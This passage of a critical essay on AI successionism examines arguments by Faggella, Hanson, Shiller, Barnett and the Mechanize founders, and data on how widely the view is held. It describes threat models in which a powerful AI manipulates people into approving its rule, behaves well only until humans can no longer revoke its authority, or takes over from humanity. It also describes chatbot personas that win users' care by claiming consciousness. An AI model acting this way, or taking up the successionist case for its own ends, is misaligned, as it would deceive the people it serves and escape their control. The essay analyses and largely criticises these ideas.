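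The definition is also open to manipulation. It requires that people would gladly prefer the machine's rule, and a machine could win that preference by being wise and kind or by being extremely persuasive. Faggella wants a successor to be much more capable than humanity, so it should be better than anyone at both. People's enthusiasm is therefore weaker evidence of a candidate's moral value when the candidate is more capable. Moravec expected robot companies to steer their customers like toddlers, and a candidate successor could use the same skill to win approval.

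A gradual handover might reduce both risks. People already judge surgeons and pilots, whose skills they don't share, by their results over many years, and withdraw their licences when things go wrong. They could similarly give AI systems limited authority and extend it slowly as they watched the results. But this works only as long as people can take the authority back. By definition, they would eventually give up that power to a worthy successor, and its good conduct before then would not prove how it would behave afterwards.

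### A reason to wait

The higher the standard, the stronger the case for delay. Suppose that a worthy successor would bring a good future lasting *T* years, that each of those years would be equally valuable, and that an unworthy one would bring nothing. Let *p* be the chance of getting a worthy one by going ahead now. If people instead wait *d* years to learn more, and this raises the chance by Δ, waiting is worthwhile when

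(*p* + Δ)(1 − *d*/*T*) > *p*

For a short delay and a long future, this comes to roughly Δ/*p* > *d*/*T*. If the good future would last a billion years, a century's delay is worthwhile if it proportionally improves the odds by more than one part in ten million. Bostrom reached a similar result in his 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste". He calculated that, for a utilitarian, cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

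Someone who cares about people alive today could object that many of them would die in the meantime of diseases that AI might have cured. Faggella can't make much use of that objection, because he asks people to take the cosmic view, in which a century is negligible. The hurry many successionists feel is hard to explain from their own premises.

A better objection is that humanity might destroy itself in some other way while it waits. With a 0.1% risk of this each year, it would have about a 90% chance of surviving a century. To make up for that risk, waiting would have to raise the chance of a worthy successor by about a tenth, for example from 50% to just over 55%. That is much more than one part in ten million, but it still seems modest for a century of research into consciousness and alignment, given how little anyone knows about either now. Faggella's standard therefore favours delay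 unless the other dangers are very large or further study would teach people almost nothing.

The calculation assumes that somebody can wait. A company that adopts Faggella's standard while its rivals ignore it will only ensure that a rival builds the successor, so the standard is of little use without the international agreement he asks for. The standard could even do harm, because a firm that wants to press ahead can claim that its own system is worthy, and nobody can prove the firm wrong as long as potentia has no agreed definition.

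## Hanson, Shiller and Barnett on AI descendants

Unlike Faggella, who asks people to take a cosmic view that few hold, Robin Hanson, Derek Shiller and Matthew Barnett start from ideas that most people already accept. Hanson points out that children have always grown up with different values from their parents. Shiller appeals to the duty to leave later generations a good world, and Barnett to the utilitarian rule that everyone's welfare counts equally. Each then argues that the idea he starts from also applies to machines.

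### Hanson on values that drift

Hanson teaches economics in Virginia and, according to George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson*, spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. In 2023 he recorded conversations about AI risk with more than a dozen people, including Faggella. He gave his conclusions that May in a blog post, *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*. He thought people's opinions depended mostly on how far they "other" AIs, meaning how far they treat them as outsiders. People who do this expect worse of AIs, just as people who favour their own race or nation expect worse of other races or nations.

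Hanson admits that causation can also run the other way, since someone who first concludes that AIs are dangerous will then regard them as strangers. So the pattern of opinion can't show that the fear is a prejudice, and his case has to rest on his claims about descendants.

Human values have changed enormously over the centuries, and Hanson thinks reason had only a modest influence on how they changed. He expects them to change faster in future, even without AI, as people gain genetic engineering and other ways to alter themselves. Anyone who wants a guarantee that AIs will keep today's values is therefore asking for something no generation has had from its descendants.

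So far, though, human values have changed within limits. Readers can still follow Achilles' grief for Patroclus about 2,700 years after Homer, presumably because their brains are much like those of his first audience. An AI need not have anything like that brain. Hanson took up this objection in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), a reply to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can predict little from how they train a mind about what it will want once it is powerful, so a superintelligence will probably want strange things and kill everyone in pursuit of them. Hanson answers that the same reasoning would count against any descendants changed by training or selection, including human ones. To those who say that AIs will change faster and are more pliable, he replies that culture makes humans very pliable too. He also doubts that clock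 time matters compared with how much the minds experience.

Clock time matters a good deal to people alive now. A woman who expects her great-great-grandchildren to hold opinions she would hate can still object to dying in ten years. A participant in the discussion of *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* made this point by parodying Hanson's view as advice to be "pretty ok with being murdered by SquiggleBots".

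Joe Carlsmith takes the history more seriously. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), he asks what would follow if human values drifted, without any AI, until the future was worthless by present standards. One natural answer is that this would be a second disaster to worry about, and that the one feared from AI would be no less serious. But this answer is uncomfortable, because the obvious remedy would be for people alive today to control what all later generations may value.

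Hanson's next premise, from a later post, *AI is Acceleration*, is that descendants have always grown more capable than their living ancestors and have come to win most conflicts with them. Ancestors, he adds, have nevertheless made great sacrifices to help them prosper. He expects the same with AIs, and warns that people could prevent it only by acquiring "unprecedented powers over descendants". He is right that the old have never kept control for long. But the young will be old themselves one day and will want the same pensions and property rights, which gives them a reason to treat the old decently that machines would lack.

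The comparison with children works only if AIs really are descendants. In his Quillette article *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), Hanson insists that they are "literally our descendants". He uses "genes" for whatever parts of a person code for her behaviour and that of her descendants, and claims that most human genes in this sense have been in culture rather than DNA for at least ten thousand years. Because developers are now giving AIs tendencies to express and value laughter, friendship, law and democracy, he concludes that AIs will pass on human genes and that fighting them would be "a huge evolutionary mistake".

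*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about cultural evolution, accuses Hanson of confusing genes with memes, units of culture that pass from mind to mind. The distinction matters because anyone can adopt a people's culture, including their enemies. Rome absorbed much Greek art, religion and philosophy, so in Hanson's sense the Romans carried Greek genes. But they still destroyed the Greek city of Corinth in 146 BC, and its people would not have been wrong to fight them.

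Hanson supports the evolutionary point with an analogy to someone who wants to stop anyone from leaving Earth because people in space would one day outnumber people on Earth and might kill them. Hanson thinks this is a blunder because, until there are people in space, there is no rival group to oppose, only two kinds of possible descendant. He allows an exception for those who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space. In the case of AI, this exception covers nearly everyone, since nearly everyone's own descendants will be human. Hanson can avoid that result only by counting AIs as each person's own descendants, which again requires the broad definition of genes.

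A reader of *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* suggested that Hanson pictures minds with unfamiliar values, while his opponents picture something that optimises without valuing anything. The reader asked whether a future of automated factories building self-driving Teslas, with no humans left, would be a good one. Hanson concedes in *AI is Acceleration* that nobody has much data on which physical systems are conscious. He treats this as another old problem that AI will merely bring on sooner, because people have always run some risk of losing consciousness when they changed their food or their tools. The comparison is strained, because someone who changes her diet starts with a brain she knows to be conscious, while nobody knows this about any machine.

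Finally, Hanson argues that people live in peace because of law and competition, and only slightly because they care about one another. He thinks the same forces can keep the peace with AIs. This is a reasonable account of how people get along with large companies, but the law protects a weak party only while someone strong has a reason to enforce it, and Hanson himself expects humans to become very weak. He predicts that once AIs can do almost all human work, wages will fall to what it costs to run an AI, which is well below what a human needs to live. He advises people to insure themselves against this, but insurance, too, would depend on those in power being willing to honour it. He also supports legal liability for runaway AI and secure systems for training.

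### What Hanson kept from the 1990s

In the 1990s Hanson was one of the transhumanists who called themselves extropians, and in 1994 their magazine, *Extropy*, published his essay "If Uploads Come First". He argued that the first human-level machine minds might be copies of human brains, that employers could copy a willing worker as cheaply as hardware allowed, and that wages would therefore drop to the cost of running one more copy. About thirty years later, in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he still expects digital minds to earn subsistence wages, in an economy that might double every few months, and to be as vulnerable to poverty, disease and war as people were several centuries ago. He also still uses the phrase "mind children", which he credits to Moravec and to Marvin Minsky, another AI pioneer.

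The uploads Hanson defended in 1994 were copies of particular people, with their memories and attachments, and it was natural to count them as human. In his 2023 article, he asks for the same welcome for AIs that are not copies of anyone, so an argument that began with a form of merger now covers replacement as well.

Hanson has recently begun to worry about "cultural drift". He believes human culture outside work is becoming less adaptive, meaning less able to survive and spread, because cultures have too little variety and competition. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he hopes people will let capitalism shape the world of AIs in ways they would never allow in their own, so that vigorous AI cultures evolve. He warns that strict alignment with human culture would prevent this. A reader asked why anyone would want such a thing, when the obvious adaptation for an AI culture would be "to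 cut us out of the loop altogether". Hanson's standard of adaptiveness does not resolve this objection, because a culture that got rid of humans and spread across the galaxy would be extremely adaptive.

The game designer Frank Lantz calls Hanson "our Nietzsche" in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, a phrase Mark Fisher had used for Land. Hanson and Land both think that competition will decide what future minds are like. But Lantz portrays Hanson as a cheerful economist looking for deals that would leave everyone better off, and Hanson seldom praises the outcome as Land did. Hanson makes the inevitability claim about change in general. He also makes a mild form of the non-resistance claim, since he thinks it is far too early for strong regulation. The closest he comes to the desirability claim is saying that AIs would add to civilisation's capacity, much as settling space would.

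### Shiller on stepping aside

Shiller, a philosopher, does make the desirability claim. His paper appeared in the journal *Bioethics* in 2017, and in it Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues as follows:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that are like natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
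3. Where people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who those generations are.
4. Land, energy and materials are finite, and would support better lives if people devoted them to artificial creatures.
5. So, once such creatures are possible, humanity should bring about its own extinction to make room for them.

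He calls the third step the Future Beneficence Principle and the conclusion the Artificial Replacement Thesis.

Shiller rules out forcing replacement on anyone and does not ask anyone to commit suicide. Humans would die out because they had artificial children instead of natural ones, or because each generation was much smaller than the last. Anyone who wanted natural children could have them. He leaves open whether humanity would do wrong by refusing, and claims only that replacement is "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species". In a footnote, he adds that it is about as plausible that people should also replace all animal life, given how much wild animals suffer.

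Shiller starts his defence of the third step with a puzzle about future people. A policy that changes the climate also changes who meets whom, and so who is born. Someone born into a hotter world can't complain that the policy made her worse off, because without it she would not exist. Yet most people think it wrong to enrich themselves when future generations would lose far more. Shiller infers that the duty must be to avoid choosing the worse of two futures, not to avoid harming particular people. Declining to bring about a better future is also choosing the worse of two, so anyone who accepts a duty not to worsen the future should accept a duty to improve it. He adds that most large policies do some good and some harm in the long run, and if only the harm counted, almost all of them would be forbidden.

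This is a strong argument against anyone who thinks people alive today never owe future people a benefit. But a duty to future generations may not include a duty to choose who they will be. Suppose geneticists found that the people of one country were much happier by temperament than their neighbours, and that nothing could close the gap. By Shiller's principle, the good and decent thing would be for the neighbours to have no more children and leave their land to the happier nation, provided they didn't mind too much. Few people would accept this, even with every safeguard against force. They could still think it wrong to ruin the climate, because people can have a duty to treat their successors well without having a duty to find the best successors available.

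The principle also applies only if people now alive would lose little. Samuel Scheffler, an American philosopher, gave a reason to doubt this in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). He imagined a world in which everyone had become infertile but nobody would die early, and argued that much of what people do, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would come to seem pointless to them. Shiller replies to worries of this kind that the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. John Danaher, a legal philosopher in Galway, partly supports him in *Why we should create artificial offspring*. Danaher agrees that people need lives like theirs to continue after they die, and argues that artificial offspring could meet this need. But his argument requires only that such offspring exist, so people could create them and still go on having children.

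Shiller considers three objections to replacement itself. The first is that imperfection gives human life its depth. He replies that designers could build in whatever imperfections are good for a creature, even a gambling problem or bad luck in love, and that it would be an astonishing coincidence if the human set of misfortunes were the ideal one. The second objection is that people could perfect themselves instead. He answers that the body was not made to be easy to repair, and that even perfect humans would need a great deal of food and space. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity. Shiller says that artificial creatures could be far more varied, and that people could also keep "a token number of human beings" in small communities.

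With that concession, the thesis concerns how much land and energy humans should keep, rather than extinction. That depends on how scarce resources are. Machines that need neither air nor soil could use the deserts, the Moon and the asteroids, and using more of these places would reduce what anyone gained by removing people from farmland.

Few philosophers seem to have published direct replies to the paper, but Shiller suggests several himself. He accepts that one can read his argument as a reason to reject its assumptions. A sceptic may deny that people owe much to future generations, which he calls an extreme view, or may find something in humanity that nothing could replace. Others may hold that artificial minds are impossible, or that nobody could ever know whether people had created one. Shiller thinks this last position is very reasonable but precarious, since science may one day explain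 consciousness. Until it does, the doubt is reason enough not to act on the conclusion. If humans died out in favour of machines that only acted as if they enjoyed their lives, nobody would be left to benefit or to correct the mistake. The second assumption is also stronger than it looks, because a developer could leave out cruelty only by controlling what a machine cares about, which is the unsolved problem of alignment.

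### Barnett on what a takeover leaves behind

Barnett, an AI researcher, made his argument in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers favour delaying advanced AI. They usually extend Bostrom's argument that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe even slightly is worth a long delay. AI might cause such a catastrophe, they reason, and delay gives researchers time to prevent it.

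Barnett thinks this treats AI too much like an asteroid. A large enough asteroid would leave nobody behind, but AIs that took over from humanity could build a civilisation across the galaxy. For a utilitarian, who counts welfare wherever it occurs, the loss would be only the difference in value between that civilisation and a human one. Barnett compares takeover to the turnover of generations, in which everyone who runs the world dies and others carry on. He says that people who still regard takeover as an almost total loss have to show that an AI civilisation would be worth much less. Otherwise, they are relying on a speciesist preference for the human species as a category.

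He says an AI takeover would be a moral disaster for the people it killed. But he points out that people alive today would also lose from delay, because advanced AI might cure the diseases they will otherwise die of. He thinks people who put the risk of extinction below about 15% have good personal reasons to want AI sooner.

Readers objected that Barnett had shifted the burden of proof, since it is a strong claim that an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one. He answered that the uncertainty was symmetric and that the right response was to suspend judgement, because an AI civilisation could be far better or far worse. Another reader argued that AIs would not care about what people care about, so the future would be worse by human standards. Barnett asked which humans' standards these were, and suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" to see how partial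 the argument sounds. He had shown his own preference in an earlier comment, where he compared AIs to children who need not share his values and said he was "pretty happy to incorporate unaligned AIs into the legal system".

An example shows how much suspending judgement can achieve. The net gain from a delay is roughly

*r*(1 − *v*)*H* + *rL* − *C*

Here *r* is how much the delay cuts the chance of takeover, *v* is the value of an AI civilisation as a fraction of a human one, and *H* is the value of humanity's long-term future. *L* is what people now alive would lose in a takeover, and *C* is what they would lose by waiting. Years of good life are a convenient unit for all the losses and gains.

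The numbers in this example are invented. A ten-year delay cuts the chance of a takeover that kills everyone from 10% to 8%, so *r* is 0.02. During the delay, 600 million people die whom AI would have given another 25 years each, so *C* is 15 billion years. A takeover would take 65 years from each of eight billion people, so *L* is 520 billion years. The delay saves 2% of that in expectation, or 10.4 billion years. People now alive therefore lose 4.6 billion years on balance by waiting, as Barnett would expect. The long-term future is either vast, with a thousand trillion years of good life, or modest, with one trillion, and the delay postpones it without shortening it.

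| Value of AI civilisation compared with human | Net gain from delay, vast future | Net gain from delay, modest future |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +20 trillion years | +15.4 billion years |
| 90% | +2 trillion years | −2.6 billion years |
| Equal | −4.6 billion years | −4.6 billion years |
| 110% | −2 trillion years | −6.6 billion years |

Barnett is right that the usual argument for delay is incomplete. If the two civilisations are equally valuable, reducing the risk of takeover does nothing for the long-term future, and the delay does more harm than good. But the argument may need only a small difference in value. Delay is justified if the AI civilisation would be less valuable than the human one by more than about one part in 4,000, assuming a vast future, or by almost a quarter, assuming a modest one. By the same arithmetic, utilitarians who assume a vast future would have to want the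 takeover and accept the deaths if they expected the AI civilisation to be even 0.1% better than a human one. If they assumed a modest future, it would have to be more than 52% better.

Someone who suspends judgement about *v* still has to average over all the possibilities, and that average need not be 1. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the machines feel nothing and their civilisation is worthless, and that otherwise it is worth 20% more than a human one. The average is then 84%, which makes delay clearly better if the future is vast. One reason to take seriously the possibility that machines feel nothing is that people know human lives contain experience and have no comparable evidence about machines. Barnett could answer that many effective altruists think consciousness depends on what a mind computes and not on what it is made of. He could also add a 10% chance that AI lives would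 be ten times as good as human ones, which alone would bring the average up to 1.

Nobody can defend any of these figures with much confidence. This uncertainty supports Barnett's claim that there is no simple utilitarian case for delay, but it weakens a utilitarian case for hurrying just as much. It also gives an impartial person a reason to learn more about *v* before anyone makes an irreversible choice.

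### Whether the future is already written

Barnett makes much the same claim about inevitability. With Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, he founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), the three compare humanity to a stream running into a valley and say that barriers can only delay its arrival. They argue that, whatever humanity decides, it will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, including machines that can replace human workers entirely.

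Part of their evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Engineers in Britain and Germany both ran jet engines in 1937, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that discoveries made only once were the exceptions that needed explaining. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, had already used this sort of evidence in *Convergence* (Kelly 2010), which cites a finding that more eminent scientists took part in more simultaneous discoveries, with Lord Kelvin involved in 30.

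Separate civilisations also came to resemble each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs, like the Spanish, had irrigation, street grids, taxes and a hereditary nobility, despite more than 10,000 years without contact. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

Simultaneous discovery shows that no single inventor is indispensable once several people are working on a problem, but not that society had to set them to work on it. It also leaves out inventions that came later than they could have, such as wheeled suitcases, which went on general sale only in the 1970s.

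The comparison with Mexico also has a major weakness. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, points out that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never on carts, even though some of them built long paved roads. He adds that Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical calculator that nobody matched for well over a thousand years, and that builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for almost two thousand. *No True Scotland* adds Cahokia, a Native American city with a powerful hierarchy but no writing. A determinist can reply that carts and writing eventually reached all these places. Drago answers that this makes the theory unfalsifiable, and that adopting an idea from elsewhere is not the same as inventing it.

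A better reply is that AI companies have rivals, so they can't safely ignore a useful invention as a society without rivals can. Barnett and his co-founders in effect rely on this when they discuss technologies that people have restricted. They say nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas could replace it. They argue that human cloning, which looks like a real counterexample, would take decades to give anyone an advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation. They think restrictions fail when a technology brings quick and overwhelming gains, and they cite the spread of nuclear weapons and the American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years.

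The history of nuclear weapons only partly supports their argument. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb within about a decade. More than sixty years later, nine countries have it, although many others could build it. South Africa built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. Treaties, inspections and alliances did not prevent the bomb's invention, but they have greatly affected which countries have it. If governments could similarly limit who has the most dangerous AI systems, the future would be very different from one in which everybody had them.

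Drago also argues that people have steered technology towards substitutes. Governments subsidised solar and wind power for years before they could compete with coal, as they now can. He thinks modern AI arrived early because Google published its research on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and donors funded OpenAI as a non-profit, neither of which was the obvious commercial choice. He wants engineers to build AI that makes human workers more competitive, and concedes that they must do so while ordinary people still have the money to buy it. Barnett and his co-founders think such tools will be outcompeted, because a better vacuum cleaner still needs a person in every room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms. Their argument is persuasive for cleaning, but less so for work in which the customer wants a human being, such as caring for children or hearing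 a criminal case.

Determinism is also a weaker reason for giving up than it sounds. *Human agency at stake* summarises a critique by Ilija Lichkovski, who argues that history can be determined and still depend on accidents. The weather obeys fixed laws too, but a small change today can alter a storm next month. Kulveit adds that humanity's ability to act together may grow, so its past failures to control technology do not show what it can do later. Neither point establishes how hard control would be, and humanity might learn to coordinate only after building superintelligence, when it would be too late.

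In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), the Mechanize founders defended their work against people who say it will destroy the world. Most of the essay replies to Yudkowsky and Soares, whose theory the founders call untestable, as Drago had called theirs. They say that AI will pass through a long intermediate period between powerless and all-powerful. They compare it to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not easily take over the world either. During that period, they argue, people will be able to "observe problems, iterate, and course-correct". This is hard to reconcile with the stream in the valley from their other essay. If people can correct the course of AI, it matters who builds each system and how much time they have to test it. The founders can make the two essays consistent by saying that the arrival of full automation is fixed but its safety is not,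 though in that case a slower arrival might be safer.

The same difficulty affects their advice. If people who want to restrain AI can change only its timing, the same is true of people who want to speed it up. Mechanize's own work would then only bring the inevitable forward by a few years, and whether that is good depends on the same balance of risks and cures as Barnett's argument about delay. The founders predict longer lives, less pain and great wealth. *Water Above the Ocean*, which accepts a good deal of technological determinism, says they devote only a paragraph and a half to these benefits and give no evidence that they would follow.

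## How many hold the view, and why it spreads

Barnett and his co-founders publish their views under their own names, as Sutton and Faggella do. But most people who build AI have never said publicly whether they would accept machines replacing humanity, so the evidence for how common successionism is among them comes largely from what a few observers have heard in private.

### Reports from inside the field

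The writer David A. Price came across the view in about 2023, when someone reposted a message of Sutton's on X. Until then, according to Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Price had divided AI researchers into optimists about alignment and "doomers" who wanted a time-out. In October 2025 he published an essay in *The Wall Street Journal* about another group, whom he called "cheerful apocalyptics" because the thought of AI pushing humanity aside did not trouble them. In the excerpts on Slashdot, he calls this "a niche position in the AI world" with some influential believers.

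Price asked Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality who does research at Microsoft, how common the position was. Lanier said, "The number of people who hold that belief is small", but added that they were in positions of great influence. In *The New Yorker* that March, he had mentioned a "crazy" idea he kept hearing at AI conferences, that having children makes people too committed to the human species. He told Price that AI researchers regularly said such things at dinners and parties, and that some thought a "reprehensible mind virus" made people favour humans over AI.

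The subject can come up often at parties even if few people hold the view. If one researcher in twenty held it, a party of twenty randomly chosen researchers would have a 64% chance of including at least one who did. A regular guest could hear the view at most parties even though 95% of researchers rejected it. Some of those who defend it over dinner may also just enjoy arguing.

Lanier works in the industry, so he has had more chances than most critics to hear such talk. But he is an outspoken critic of Silicon Valley, and a critic may remember shocking remarks better than dull ones. The story also grew as others retold it. The word "secretly" in Landymore's title is wrong about Sutton and Faggella, who speak openly. Being untroubled by an outcome is also different from hoping for it. Landymore points out in the article that Sutton does not run a large technology company or design its models,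 so at least one of the best-known believers has less power over the industry than Lanier's remark suggests.

Other observers disagree about how common successionism is. Samuel, who had just attended Faggella's invitation-only symposium in New York, wrote in Vox that it is "not a fringe view". Shapiro, who used to hold the view, describes a "growing, but still small, chorus". Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes a 2023 academic paper that says the sentiment that people should develop AI as fast as possible without restrictions is "alarmingly common" among leading AI researchers. But Andreessen shares that sentiment and still expects humans to remain masters of their machines, so a count of accelerationists would overstate the number of successionists.

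Critch has given the only rough percentages. He recalled that more than 5% of the AI professionals with whom he had discussed extinction risk argued that extinction by AI would be morally acceptable, and that about another 5% argued that it would be good. These people were not a random sample. Critch is a known opponent of extinction, and some successionists might seek him out for an argument while others might keep quiet, so his figures could be too high or too low.

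In the comments on his post about healthtech, Critch puts the chance of extinction through loss of control over an early AGI at about 35%. He adds another 50% for a slower process, which he attributes to successionism, in which people gradually turn industry over to machines until the economy no longer needs or supports humans. Critch calls this process "effectively consensual for at least a small fraction of humans", so on his account a few willing people may be enough. One commenter objected that most political and economic power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction, and that convincing them it was coming would be the harder task. If so, most of those who let it happen would be inattentive rather than successionist.

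### Who counts as a successionist

Some people would be hard to classify even with a perfect record of what they say in private. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a conversation she had within three weeks of moving to San Francisco. A man who builds AI at one of the large laboratories told her he could see no future for humanity after superintelligence except permanent rule by a machine, which he hoped would be benevolent. He said this was not his preferred outcome but was much better than everyone dying. Teslo found that many people in the city regard handing control to a benevolent AI as one of the better possibilities.

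The man says succession is inevitable and seems to have stopped resisting it, but he doesn't say it is desirable. He accepts control succession as a lesser evil and dreads extinction. A poll might count him with Faggella if it asked whether he could accept AI rule, but not if it asked whether he wanted it.

Public statements can be just as hard to classify. In October 2026 Musk, who had presented himself in court that April as humanity's defender, posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then passes control to the main system. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers thought Musk wanted digital minds to replace the human species, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the post "terrifying". The metaphor suggests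 that people would hand over control, but not necessarily that they would disappear, since a bootloader normally stays on the machine after it has run. Musk didn't say what should happen to people afterwards.

The total also depends on where one draws the line between replacement and merger. Torres thinks most people who share Silicon Valley's dominant worldview favour some form of merger. The view may be common in the industry if they are included, but it is probably much rarer if only those who would give way to unrelated machines count.

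### What surveys have measured

Researchers have asked thousands of people how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but they do not appear to have published a survey asking AI researchers whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity. There is therefore no representative figure for how many AI researchers are successionists.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the largest survey of the field, in which 2,778 researchers took part in 2023. Different groups answered three versions of a question about extinction. One version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean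 is much higher because a minority gave very large figures. These estimates don't show whether the researchers fear the outcome, are resigned to it or would welcome it.

Grace and colleagues also asked how good or bad human-level AI would be for humanity in the long run, and gave human extinction as an example of an "extremely bad" effect. Most people would agree, but a respondent who thought extinction would be fine as long as the machines flourished had no way to say so.

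A future survey could easily fill this gap. If 1,321 randomly chosen researchers answered a question about acceptability and 5% said yes, the sampling error would be about 1.2 percentage points in either direction. Wording the question would be harder, because it would have to distinguish machines that govern living people from machines that outlive them, and approval of either outcome from an expectation that it will happen. People with an unpopular opinion might also decline to answer, even anonymously.

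A survey at Harvard University shows that the views of a single audience can be misleading. The organisers of a public event on AI risk gave the audience a version of the extinction question from the 2023 survey. Before the event, the average answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' average, and the median was between 40% and 60%. The organisers' paper, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, attributes the difference partly to the audience having chosen to come. It also notes that the question's wording had changed and that AI had advanced in the two years since the first survey. People who accept an invitation to discuss humanity's successor may differ from AI researchers just as much, but in another direction.

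Surveys of the public have the same gap. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that in a 2023 survey of Americans, 47.9% agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction" and 57.2% agreed that humanity would be able to control powerful AI systems. These answers show what people expect but not whether they would mind extinction, although 72.4% called AI safety one of the most important issues in the world, which suggests that most would.

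The closest thing to a measure of public opinion is *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), for which 1,100 people rated statements about what AI might do within ten years. On a scale from bad to good, "destroys humanity" averaged −43.4% and "can no longer be controlled by humans" averaged −45.8%, so respondents disliked both experiential and control succession, at least in these crude forms. But they rated AI that "leads to personal loneliness" about the same, at −43.5%, and AI that criminals misuse much worse, at −66.1%. Few people can think loneliness is as bad as the end of humanity. Respondents probably rated dangers they could picture more harshly than ones they found hard to believe in, which makes the ratings a poor measure of what they would accept. The averages also don't show whether a few respondents would have welcomed the end of humanity.

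### Kulveit on the comfort of succession

Kulveit, who works on AI safety in Prague, is more interested in why people adopt the view than in how many hold it. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* he treats ideas as competing for space in people's minds. An idea may spread because it is true or useful, because it includes a call to pass it on, or because it relieves some discomfort, which he thinks is the main reason successionism spreads.

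He explains the discomfort with predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and tries to reduce its errors. A person can also hold two beliefs that predict different things, such as "I am a good person" and "my work may kill everyone". The conflict is unpleasant, and an idea that removes it will be attractive whether or not it is true. Kulveit lists five such conflicts around AI:

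1. Most people who build AI know the basic arguments that it is dangerous, yet they want to be the heroes of their own lives.
2. Even safe progress may make human achievements and choices matter less, and the prospect of becoming obsolete is sad.
3. The thought of a catastrophe that ends everything of value is so dreadful that people look for ways to play it down or see it differently.
4. People want to be on the winning side, so they feel pressure to welcome whatever looks inevitable.
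5. A few centuries of experience have taught people that technology makes life better, and warnings about AI contradict that lesson.

Successionism relieves all five. If machines are humanity's rightful heirs, the engineer who builds them is doing something noble, and she can see her own obsolescence as a kind of parenthood. She can also see the catastrophe as a handover, count herself on the winning side, and keep believing that progress is good. Kulveit expects the pressure to be strongest among people close to the AI laboratories, and to grow as human-level AI gets closer.

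But an engineer has easier ways to find relief. She can tell herself that the risk is small, that it is better for responsible people to build AI first, or that she has to work at a laboratory to make AI safer. Kulveit calls successionism a "less common but unsurprising" solution. His theory is therefore consistent with Lanier's impression that believers are few.

### Old ideas in new combinations

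Kulveit argues that people usually form new ideologies by recombining existing ideas, and that the combinations that best relieve the tension survive. He sorts the older ideas in successionism into four kinds.

Some of the ideas that help successionism spread make the loss of humanity seem smaller. Kulveit cites contempt for human cruelty and irrationality, collective guilt about the environment, and a tweet in which Faggella called "dumb apes forever" a poor ending for life on Earth. Other ideas give machines a higher moral standing. Opponents of racism and speciesism taught people to extend moral concern to outsiders, and successionists apply that lesson to AI. In this group, Kulveit also quotes Moravec's description of future machines as "ourselves in more potent form" and cites Sutton's remark that people guide their children and do not treat them as machines to control. A third kind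 of idea presents succession as destiny, as the Mechanize founders do. The last is admiration for strength and speed, which Kulveit traces to Nietzsche and the Italian Futurists and also finds in Andreessen.

This is one explanation of why the revival sounds so much like the writing of the 1990s. People under the same pressure might pick up the image of AI as a child without having read *Mind Children*. Sutton's case has a simpler explanation, since he put Moravec's graph on his slides.

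Moravec is also a problem for the theory. He published his case in 1988, when he expected human-level machines to be some forty years away and his own robots were learning to cross a room. The only tension he expressed was sadness at being upstaged, which he hoped to escape by becoming a machine himself. Land built no machines, so he had no such guilt to relieve. The tension Kulveit describes is very unlikely to have produced the original view, but it may help explain why more people find it attractive now.

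Kulveit points out that AI systems themselves can now spread these ideas, as they could not in the 1990s. Chatbots can take on personas that express beliefs and pass them to users. He argues that without moderation, the personas that last are those that persuade people to look after them by claiming to be conscious or forming an emotional bond. Such personas often talk about a partnership between humans and AI and offer grand theories of history. Companies, by contrast, want assistants to seem harmless and often instruct them to deny being conscious. Kulveit places Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 between the two, because they call succession theoretically possible but emphasise protecting humans.

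He admits that the overall effect is unclear, and he gives no measurements. A user convinced by a chatbot that it has feelings might support legal protection for AI systems without believing that humanity should give way to them. Researchers could test his suggestion by asking users for their opinions about succession before and after months of conversation with different models.

### A culture that prefers the impersonal

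A critic of successionism attributes its spread to a culture that prepares people to find the idea natural, whereas Kulveit describes a pressure on individuals. The critic's explanation appears in a series of essays first published on the blog No Set Gauge and then posted on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write.

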